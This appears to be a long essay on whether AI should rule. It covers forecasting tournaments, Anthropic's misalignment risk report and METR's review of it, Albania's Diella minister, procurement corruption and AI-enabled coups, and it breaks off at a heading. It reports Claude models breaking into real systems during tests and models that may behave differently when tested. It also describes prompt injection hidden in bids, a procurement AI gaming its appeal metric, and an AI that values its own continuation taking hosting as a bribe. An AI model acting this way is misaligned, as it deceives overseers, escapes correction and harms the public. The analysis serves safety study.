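A people can act together without elections. In 1833, British people sent Parliament petitions against slavery with more than a million signatures, though most signers couldn't vote. Under AI rule, people could still run charities, open their homes to refugees and persuade one another to live better. Donahue's objection therefore depends on politics being an especially important way for a people to act together. That is plausible for things only law can do, such as abolishing slavery, but less plausible for things people can do without law.

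The abolition of slavery also shows how much harm can result from leaving a people to achieve justice for itself. An organised campaign against the slave trade began in Britain in 1787, but Parliament didn't pass the act to free about 800,000 people in its colonies until 1833. A just and powerful AI that took office in 1787 would have freed the people enslaved there at once. The British would then have had no abolition campaign to be proud of, but hundreds of thousands of people would have been spared up to 46 years of slavery. Nobody could reasonably tell those people that Britain's moral record was worth the wait. A people left to make its own moral choices can choose badly, and others usually suffer when it does.

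Donahue's objection can't outweigh the need to end grave injustice, but it may outweigh smaller improvements. If a country is already fairly just, and AI rule would only bring a better tax code and shorter hospital queues, its citizens could sensibly prefer to keep making their own decisions. The objection is therefore a reason to value democracy where it works tolerably well. It gives little reason to reject AI rule for people living under a cruel or incompetent government, whom AI rule would help most.

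### Choosing the AI as an achievement

A defender of AI rule could argue that installing the AI would itself be a moral achievement. If a nation debated the question for years and voted to give up power because it recognised how much harm its own mistakes had done, that might be the most admirable thing it ever did. But it would be only one achievement, and the citizens' grandchildren would have no part in it.

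Regular votes on whether to keep the AI would help if people understood the alternatives and could really go back to governing themselves. Each generation could then take some credit, but only for choosing a good ruler, much as a man who hires an excellent ghostwriter can be proud of his choice but not of the books. The AI would still decide whether to go to war and whom to let into the country. Voters in a representative democracy also delegate such choices, but they can argue with their representatives on more or less equal terms, and some of them become representatives themselves.

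If collective achievement is valuable, as Donahue's objection holds, then correct decisions must take it into account. An AI that decides correctly would therefore leave some decisions to the people, and might step in only to prevent disasters. I think many of the decisions it left alone would still count as achievements. A climber on a safety rope has still climbed the mountain, and a people can still make many good or bad choices even if an AI stands ready to stop a genocide. But the AI would decide how much to leave to the people. If it could take back any decision it disliked, they would be free only where it agreed to let them be, which is the domination problem again. A constitution that fixed the AI's emergency powers, and that humans could amend, would address much of this problem, but the system would no longer be AI epistocracy in the full sense.

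### Alienation from laws that others make

Some philosophers defend democracy on grounds of autonomy and self-determination. As Lechterman presents their view, policies we had no part in making would alienate us from the world they created, even if they served our interests perfectly. Having a voice lets us see our society as something we made.

This is close to Donahue's objection, but either can apply without the other. An AI that knew its citizens well might give them laws that they fully identified with. They would then have little reason to feel alienated, but Donahue could still object that they hadn't achieved anything. Conversely, a citizen of a democracy may share in her country's achievements and still feel completely alienated from its laws, because she has been on the losing side of every election.

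The alienation objection may also apply to existing democracies. Nobody alive today wrote the American constitution, and every generation grows up under laws that other people made. A defender of the objection can reply that the living could change those laws, and that leaving them in place is a kind of authorship. This reply works where change is realistic, but amending the American constitution is so hard that most citizens will never have a real chance to do it. If a small chance of changing the law is enough to prevent alienation, a realistic power to overrule or replace the AI should be enough too. If a small chance isn't enough, many citizens of existing democracies are already alienated.

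Lechterman doesn't claim to know how much alienation matters, but he suspects that many people would accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice. Their willingness would depend a great deal on their circumstances. An innocent man in prison would hardly mind that a machine made the law that freed him. A comfortable citizen who already gets most of what she wants from politics would gain less from the machine's laws, and might reasonably prefer to keep helping to make the laws herself.

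## Examining an AI for office: tests of ability and character

Philosophers debating epistocracy assume an AI that judges better than anyone. But a country that wanted to put a real AI in office would have to find out how well it judges and what it is trying to achieve. Meritocrats have always had the same problem with people, and imperial China worked on it for longer than anyone else.

### Essays on the classics

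The Chinese state first tried to select for virtue directly. From the second century BCE, the Han dynasty made local governors recommend people to the court as "filially pious and incorrupt", eventually one for every 200,000 households. Powerful officials recommended one another's relatives and expected the favour to be returned. In 132 CE the court began to examine the nominees, but by the end of the dynasty a few elites still controlled the recommendations and justified their control by claiming moral superiority. The next system graded candidates partly on integrity, and most of the top grades again went to elite families.

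Written examinations were harder for a family to control. The Sui dynasty introduced them around 600, and later dynasties expanded them. In the easier of the two main Tang exams, candidates saw a phrase from a classic text and wrote out the paragraph it came from. Five right answers out of ten were enough to pass. The harder exam also covered history and the drafting of official documents. The Ming dynasty narrowed the content mostly to orthodox Confucian texts, and candidates wrote about them in "eight-legged essays", which had a fixed sequence of parts. By the nineteenth century, two or three million people a year sat the exams, and about 1% passed.

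With so much at stake, candidates memorised published model essays, hired substitutes and smuggled in tiny books. Song dynasty officials covered the names on the papers and had clerks recopy them so that examiners couldn't recognise a friend's handwriting. This made the marking fairer, but it didn't make an essay on Mencius any better at predicting whether its author could repair a dike or judge a lawsuit. Later papers in the exam covered policy, but examiners gave most weight to the essays on the classics. Reformers eventually blamed the system for holding back science and technology, and the government abolished it in 1905.

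Even an exam unrelated to the job can pick able people, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who has mastered the classics is probably clever and diligent enough to learn tax law. The same inference is much weaker for an AI, whose abilities don't cluster as ours do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes an AI forecasting agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but says such agents can't always open web pages that any person can read. An exam for an AI therefore has to be much closer to the work of government.

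Bell would use exams only to test intellectual ability. For social skill, he would rely on age and experience, since people tend to get better at dealing with others as they grow older. For virtue, he would rely largely on the judgment of colleagues of the same rank, who see how an official behaves when no superior is watching. They are likely to notice a bully or a thief, but people who rate one another can also trade favours, as the Han governors did. A secret ballot would make such trades harder to enforce, though it would also let rivals vote down an honest colleague without giving a reason.

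Examiners can't infer an AI's social skill from its age, but they could test that skill directly by having the AI negotiate with a thousand people and asking them later whether they would deal with it again. Civil servants who had worked with the AI could also rate its character. They would catch an AI that was careless or rude, but probably not one that was pleasant to work with and had bad goals.

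### Forecasting as a test of ability

Forecasting tournaments are the best exams in political judgment that AI systems now take. The questions are about real events, nobody can look up the answers in advance, and the marking doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion.

The Metaculus Cup is the most popular tournament for humans on Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives entrants new topical questions every week. Bots may enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the Cup. A month earlier, de Neufville had found AI agents in five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he describes such successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. The ranking in an open tournament depends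 partly on who enters and how many questions they answer.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. If the true probability is 70%, the bots lose about 2 points per question on average.

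In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 against professional forecasters over 93 questions, about what a team would score if it kept saying 39% when the right answer was 70%. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus put the bots' average at −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots averaged −0.26 on the questions from May to August, which is like saying 67% when the right answer is 70%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

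The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark that compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a candidate could have done very well on those questions by copying the market price.

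These results fall just short of what AI epistocracy requires. In the summer comparison, four of the professionals each beat every individual bot. But a meritocrat choosing a finance minister has to compare the AI with the other candidates, and hardly any politician could match a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots also closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year.

Selection mattered among the bots too. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, far worse than the best ten. This somewhat supports the epistocrat's view that a well-chosen few can beat a larger crowd, at least when an objective score identifies them, but nobody has such a score for most political decisions.

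### From forecasting to governing

A typical question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. Metaculus could score the answer within months, whereas a pension reform may take forty years to succeed or fail. The tournaments therefore measure short-range judgment, but a government's worst mistakes are often in long-range judgment.

A government also has to predict what would happen under each of its options, but examiners can check only the prediction for the option it picks. Suppose an AI predicts 5% unemployment if the minimum wage rises and 4% if it doesn't. The government raises it, and unemployment turns out to be 5%. The first prediction was right, but nobody will know whether the second was, and the advice depended on the difference between them. Examiners could get around part of this problem with randomised trials. If a government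 tries a policy in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, the AI can predict the results for both groups before anyone publishes them. That would be a much better exam for office than predicting car deliveries, though governments can't run such trials for decisions like going to war or adopting a constitution.

De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why the event is likely and what would make it less so. A ruler's forecasts can also change the outcome. A tournament bot may safely put the chance of a bank run at 30%, but a governing AI that announced this figure might cause one.

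Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle what a government should do. Two AIs might agree that a dam would cut electricity prices by a fifth and force 10,000 people out of their homes, but disagree about whether to build it. A forecasting tournament would give them the same score, so a country that appointed one of them based on that score would be adopting its goals without having examined them.

Examiners could test more of the job by putting the AI in charge of a simulated country, with people playing the opposition, the unions and foreign governments. They would see which goals it pursued, how it struck bargains and whether it kept them. But the simulated economy would follow its designers' theory of how economies work, so an AI might get top marks for governing in line with that theory. Leadership is especially hard to simulate because part of it is persuading people to accept real losses,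 which the players would not face.

### METR's review of Anthropic's models

The nearest thing to an examination in virtue is the work on misalignment by AI companies and outside evaluators. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If a model did try to do harm, Anthropic thinks safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage.

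The claim about unknown misalignment is the closest to a judgment of character. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. It says each makes severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

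Weak pieces of evidence add up to strong evidence only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned, and it then passes four checks. A good AI always passes each check, and a misaligned one passes each half the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls to about 1.5%. If they share a blind spot, so that passing one means passing them all, the chance falls only to 11%. Anthropic lists one possible blind spot among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave differently when they do.

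In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

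This is a reasonable basis for continuing to use the models, but a poor one for giving an AI political power. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, we lose that reassurance once it becomes more capable or controls an army and a treasury. A meritocrat wants a highly capable ruler, so the main reason METR's researchers accepted Anthropic's conclusion could never apply to a successful candidate.

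METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another of Anthropic's claims, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but it also had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An examining body for AI rulers would also need to be able to run its own tests, because the company that builds a candidate has an interest in its passing.

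For the October review, the researchers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, but the review is still weaker evidence than one Anthropic had no power to change. The same was true of examination results under the Tang dynasty, when examiners submitted the list of successful candidates to the grand chancellor, who could change it. Even if he left the list as it was, his power to change it made it weaker evidence of the candidates' merit.

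Giving examiners deeper access doesn't necessarily help the public. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That is a fair concern for a business, but citizens who had to accept an AI's rule on the word of its examiners could reasonably ask to see the evidence.

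### Examining a person and examining an AI

An AI is in several ways much easier to examine than a person. An examiner can offer it a bribe thousands of times, erasing its memory each time so that it doesn't learn to expect a trap. If it refuses in 3,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it would accept fewer than one in 1,000 bribes of the same kind. No human official has ever passed such a test. But an AI that passed could still accept many bribes if it made a million decisions a day, and the test wouldn't cover kinds of bribe the examiners hadn't thought of.

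Examiners can also give identical copies of an AI the same case with one detail changed. If an AI judge gives a man a longer sentence when his name sounds foreign, the comparison shows it, whereas a human judge can always point to some other difference between two real cases. Ming dynasty examiners had only a candidate's essay to go on, but researchers can also look inside an AI for activity associated with deception, although they can interpret only part of what they find.

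A complete record of an AI's conduct is useful only if somebody reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered in August that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as serious.

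No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so using an AI was sensible. But it meant one Claude model was checking the conduct of others, and the checker may have shared their faults, as in any peer assessment among AI systems. The August risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

An AI's developers can also retrain it after it fails a test. If it takes a bribe, they can train it until it refuses. It may then have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise that kind of offer, much as a candidate who had memorised enough model essays could write a good one without understanding the classics. Examiners could keep some tests secret from the developers, but each test loses some of its value once the developers learn why their system failed it.

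The AI that passes may also not govern for long. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's researchers published their review on 20 October, a long gap in AI development. Even small changes matter. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, combined models and search tools from several companies, so an update by any of them could have changed the forecaster without its maker doing anything. A country could freeze the version it had examined, but its ruler would then fall further behind the best available AI every month, which is an odd result for a meritocracy. If the country accepted updates, it would need to repeat the exam each time and would be tempted to skip the slow parts.

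Human candidates for high office usually have a record going back decades. Colleagues have seen them tired, frightened and passed over for promotion, and a Chinese official has run a county and perhaps a province before reaching the top. An AI could build a similar record by starting with a small town's budget and moving up. This would be much better than appointing it on test results alone, and copies working in many towns could gain experience faster than any person.

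But no junior post tests how a candidate behaves when nobody can remove it. A county secretary who tried to seize power would soon be in prison, so his obedience is weak evidence of what he would do as head of state. The same is true of an AI running a town. People have often made this mistake about human rulers, but they have thousands of past rulers to learn from, and know roughly how often power corrupts and what the early signs are. There are no past AI rulers, so the first AI to hold power that nobody could take back would be tested on this only once it was in office.

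## Albania's AI minister and the promise of incorruptible government

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, though no AI has yet held power that nobody could take back. He said Diella would make public procurement free of corruption. Procurement is how the state buys everything from software to roads, and Tirana Times describes it as one of the most corruption-prone parts of the Albanian state. Rama argued that nobody can bribe an AI because it has no relatives, debts or appetite for money.

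### What Diella was and what it did

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it guided people to the right service or document. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI also runs the portal and answers to the prime minister's office.

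Diella's title meant much less in law than the headlines suggested, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, which rules out software. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*, the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for the virtual minister. Rama would therefore have to answer for any contract Diella awarded unlawfully.

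The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government because her contract covered only an assistant on e-Albania. She asked for Diella's suspension as minister until a final ruling. The government denies misusing her likeness. Neither challenge had removed Diella by 17 November 2026. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the virtual minister presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message that day.

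More than a year after the appointment, the government was still describing Diella's work on tenders as a plan for the future. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate bids, but that the government hadn't fully explained how. In October the economy minister expected the state to begin using AI in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. An undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's target as the autumn of the following year. In November, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, Rama said that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella and that humans would still make the decisions.

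On that description, Diella is a chatbot with a minister's title, and it may in time advise the officials who award contracts. That doesn't make it a case of AI rule, or even of algocracy.

Nobody has published a measurement of Diella's effect on tenders. Rama claimed in November that procedures without competition had fallen by 92.3%, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), but Diella can hardly have caused the fall because it hadn't started work on tenders. Once it starts, Albania could measure its effect by introducing Diella in a randomly chosen half of the country's purchasing bodies and comparing the two halves on the number of bidders per tender, the prices they pay for similar goods and the share of appeals that succeed.

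### The case against the agency

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, accused eight people of manipulating AKSHI's tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest, while two businessmen accused of creating the group had escaped. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by a network of journalists, adds that prosecutors allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that the authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized.

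Prosecutors suspect that the criteria in some high-value tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Tirana Times reports that they accuse other businessmen of sham bidding and fictitious invoices. They also accuse the group of using violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals, and suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

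Prosecutors hadn't indicted anyone by August 2026. They arrested one of the businessmen at the end of that month, and in October the agency's former director still had to report to them twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The allegations may turn out to be false. Diella's development isn't among the suspect tenders, so the case isn't evidence that the AI is corrupt. The case is still relevant because the allegations describe in detail how people corrupt a tender, and most of the alleged methods would have worked just as well with an honest AI choosing the winner.

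### An official with no relatives

Bribery works only on an official who wants something, such as money, a job for his son or silence about an affair. A briber can try to frighten an official who wants nothing. A system like Diella has no use for anything a construction company can offer, and no family to threaten. It also easily meets Bell's minimum standard of virtue, because it has no private interests to serve with public money.

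Governments had this idea long before computers. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city so that he would belong to none of the local factions. He usually served for a year or less, and the rules often forbade him to bring close relatives or to dine with citizens. But the cities still checked his conduct. When his term ended, he had to stay in town while auditors, who could fine him, heard complaints against him.

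They were right to audit him, because an official without private interests may still serve the public badly. If a city chose its road contractors by lottery, nobody could bribe their way to a contract, but the roads would be terrible. An AI's incorruptibility removes one motive for bad decisions, which could help a great deal in a country like Albania. It doesn't show that the AI is competent or has the right goals, and everyone around the AI still has the same motives as before.

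### Corruption through data and paperwork

Suppose a ministry wants software that would cost €7 million in a fair competition. Three companies secretly belong to one ring and bid €10 million, €10.8 million and €11.5 million. Honest companies can't bid because an official has written the tender to require experience that only the ring's members have. An AI that picks the cheapest valid bid will choose the €10 million one, and the public will lose €3 million even though the AI has made no mistake and taken no bribe.

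Officials can also cheat after a contract is awarded, by certifying work that nobody did or approving expensive changes. An honest evaluator doesn't prevent this unless it also checks deliveries, and then it depends on whoever reports what arrived.

Bidders can attack the AI more directly by hiding instructions in their documents. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text on a white background. A company could try the same with a bid. This costs less than a bribe and is less likely to be reported to the police, unless someone has designed the AI to report such attempts.

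An AI with a broader role could stop much of this. 24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* advertises one-click access to more than 40 registers. If those include company ownership, an AI could detect that three rival bidders have the same owner, or that they have taken turns winning for years. It could also review every award whether or not a loser appeals, which would leave much less reason to kidnap someone to make him withdraw. But the AI would rely on the data in the registers, and officials who now take bribes to choose a winner could take them to enter false data instead.

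### Corruption through owners and instructions

Whoever sets the AI's instructions can change which company wins without altering the data. Suppose company A scores 100 for price and 60 for quality, while company B scores 80 for price and 100 for quality. If price counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 88 points to 86. If price counts for 60%, B wins by 88 to 84. Both weightings are reasonable, and the AI applies either one perfectly. A minister who knows what the companies are likely to offer can pick the weighting that favors his friends.

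A minister who wanted to do this with human evaluators would have to pressure many committees, and some of their members might refuse or tell someone. With one AI, he needs to change only one set of instructions. The AI's lack of private interests doesn't prevent this, since it has no reason of its own to resist him. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant 83 planned AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his ruling party.

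Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse the extreme version of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. If AI could do this work, a few people could take or keep power without persuading many others to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover.

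Whether a coup succeeds has sometimes depended on the cooperation of officials. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of mutinous troops occupied the government quarter in Berlin. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank wouldn't pay out money on his signature, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. If an AI had run the treasury and followed instructions from anyone with the password, Kapp could have got the money by getting the password.

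But engineers could build the treasury differently. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. A system that reliably did this would be a better obstacle than the German civil service was, because every copy would refuse and Kapp couldn't have frightened or promoted any of them. Anyone who can retrain or replace the system can remove the refusal, though, so it is a real protection only if no single person or office can do that alone. Albania's arrangement is a poor model, since Rama is responsible for the virtual minister and his office also supervises the agency that built it.

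### Corruption through the AI's own goals

The incorruptibility argument assumes that the AI has no aims apart from its task. That is a fair assumption about a chatbot that follows scripts, but it may not be true of a highly capable AI, and current tests can't rule out misaligned goals.

Suppose developers train a procurement AI to keep successful appeals low, reasoning that fair decisions rarely lose on appeal. The AI may learn that the easiest way to avoid losing appeals is to give contracts to the companies with the best lawyers. Those companies would get richer at the public's expense, much as if they had bought the contracts with bribes, though nobody had paid one or given a dishonest instruction.

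An AI with goals of its own might also be open to bribes. If it valued its own continued operation, for example, a data-centre company could offer to host a copy of it in return for a contract. Such an offer would be unfamiliar to anti-corruption investigators, who would be looking for bank transfers and property.

A corrupt minister also has some reason to keep the country going, because he lives in it and steals from it. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might have no such reason once it could manage without them. Its lack of interest in money does not reduce this risk, which is remote for a system that answers questions about birth certificates but is the main worry about giving lasting power to a highly capable AI.

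### Whether an AI is easier to police

A defender of AI government can accept all of this and still prefer the AI, because it is easier to inspect than an official. A government can store every document the AI reads, instruction it receives and score it gives. Auditors can then rerun a tender with the companies' names swapped to check for favouritism. Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. In November he promised that losing bidders could check the paperwork page by page.

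This is a good reply, but it depends on who keeps the logs. An agency whose leaders are accused of rigging tenders shouldn't be the only one holding the evidence. The state audit office and the courts could keep copies, and the system could publish a digital fingerprint of each entry as it is made. This is a short code computed from the text, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Fingerprints would expose later tampering, but not a delivery note that was false when an official entered it, so inspectors would still have to visit some of the roads.

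The government would also have to publish the AI's instructions and scoring weights before companies bid, and let auditors confirm that the published version is the one in use. This could be difficult for a system like Diella, which relies on technology from outside companies. If a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model, auditors may be unable to reproduce earlier results. Publishing everything would also let companies tailor their bids to the AI's scoring. The government could publish the scoring rules but keep its fraud checks secret from bidders, as long as independent auditors could see both.

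Rama's promise that humans will still make the decisions will reassure people who don't want a machine in charge, but it means companies can still bribe the officials who are free to ignore Diella. One compromise would let officials overrule the AI only in writing, with reasons that every bidder can read. It would then be easy to see if an official kept overruling it in favour of the same company.

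Someone must also be able to use the evidence safely. Losing bidders have the strongest motive to read the logs because they have contracts at stake, but they are also the people whom the group at AKSHI allegedly threatened. A bidder who found proof of fraud might have good reason to keep quiet unless prosecutors would protect them and were willing to investigate the prime minister's own officials, as SPAK has done. With such prosecutors, complete logs would make corruption much easier to prove.

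## Accountability when citizens cannot judge the ruler's decisions

Complete logs help people oversee an AI only if someone can understand them. An auditor can see the problem if a log shows that three bidders have the same owner. But a highly capable AI might reject a bid because of thousands of weak signals that no auditor could weigh. In Albania, the prime minister is at least legally responsible for Diella's mistakes. An AI that ruled in its own right would itself have to account for its decisions to people who might not understand its explanations.

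### Rost's six requirements

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks whether such an authority could be legitimate. His premise is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Rawls thought political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens have to be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit thinks people are free from domination only if they can contest what their rulers do, which requires them to notice when a ruler is acting arbitrarily. Joseph Raz requires less of citizens. He thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They can know this from its record without understanding its reasoning, but they still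 have to be able to judge the record.

Rost tests the premise on a case that is generous to the AI. A superintelligent system has a limited mandate, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then sets six requirements, and illustrates each with an existing institution:

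1. Legitimacy. The arrangement must meet some defensible standard for the right to rule, and explain why ability gives the AI authority and doesn't just make it a useful adviser. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but only with warnings about its limitations. Rost considers this a partial failure, because trade secrecy hid the program's workings from the people it affected.
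2. Accountability. The authority must be open about its decisions, justify them to a suitable body, and face sanctions if it performs badly. Central banks largely pass. They publish minutes, their governors testify to legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else.
3. Corrigibility. Humans must be able to correct the authority or shut it down, without needing abilities they don't have. Roman dictators held office for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Modern emergency powers have tended to last longer and spread further than their authors intended.
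4. Non-domination. The governed must have effective ways to contest and control the authority. Courts, national governments and the European Parliament all check the European Commission, but Rost thinks some domination remains because citizens have little political control over it.
5. Subsidiarity. The authority should act only where lower levels of government can't do the job, and something must stop its mandate from growing. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on workers' collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but the rules didn't oblige it to, and it gave a different reason.
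6. Institutional resilience. The rest of the system must keep working if the authority fails. Financial regulation did badly on this in 2007 and 2008, when several weaknesses made one another worse. Later reforms added backup layers but left much of the old structure in place.

Rost's assessments are structured judgments. He gives no numerical scores and examines each institution on only one requirement. He says that a proposal is inadequate if it fails any one of the six requirements, but concedes that existing unelected bodies don't meet all of them perfectly. A defender of AI rule could fairly ask whether the European Commission would meet all six.

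### Which failures have a remedy

Rost judges that the AI fails on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, though he thinks better institutions might fix the last two. Several AIs that check one another would be more resilient than one. For subsidiarity, an independent body could enforce written limits on the AI's mandate, but this would be hard because the mandate could grow in three ways that Rost describes. Legislatures may give the AI more to do because it has done well. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers, succeed, and get approval afterwards. And problems cross the boundaries between fields, so an AI in charge of pandemics soon has reasons to get involved in schools and airports. Voters might approve each of these steps without ever deciding that the AI should run most of the government.

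Rost thinks the other two failures, domination and lack of legitimacy, need new political theory. When officials dominate people, reformers can limit their powers or replace them. If the domination comes from the gap in ability, replacing one superintelligent system with another doesn't remove it. Legitimacy fails because citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for interpreting AI might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all of the AI's reasoning and still not follow it. He expects incomprehensibility, because an AI that used only reasoning humans can follow would lose its advantage over them.

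That last step does not always hold, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A timetable for a school of 1,000 pupils is very hard to construct, but anyone can check whether two classes are in the same room at the same time. An AI could find many policies by methods nobody understands and still defend them with reasons that people can check. Rost's argument is stronger for decisions that people cannot check in this way. If the AI recommends giving up a province to prevent a war in thirty years, citizens can understand the recommendation but cannot tell whether it would prevent the war.

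Accountability and corrigibility also fail, but Rost thinks technical progress could fix them. This is optimistic about corrigibility. If an AI accepts correction because it is aligned, the requirement just restates the alignment problem. Nobody has shown how to build constraints that a superintelligent AI couldn't evade, and an AI too weak to resist correction wouldn't be superintelligent. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI would work out for itself that it governs better if people can trust and correct it. That would be good news, but people's ability to correct the AI would then depend on its goodwill.

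His best observation is that the requirements stop working as separate safeguards when the authority is superintelligent. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still see that inflation is at 9% and appoint a new governor. But understanding a superintelligent authority's reasons, evaluating its performance and contesting its decisions all depend on the same human ability to judge what it is doing, so people who lose that ability lose all three protections at once.

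One might object that Rost took his requirements from democratic theory, so an AI defined as smarter than everyone was bound to fail them. He replies that his framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test wouldn't. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but an instrumentalist could still reject the requirements that the AI fails. Rost's better answer is that instrumentalists also need citizens to be able to judge, because anyone who supports the AI for its results has to be able to tell whether those results are good. The AI may be the only one able to tell whether the usual measures still capture what people care about.

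### Danaher's argument from opacity

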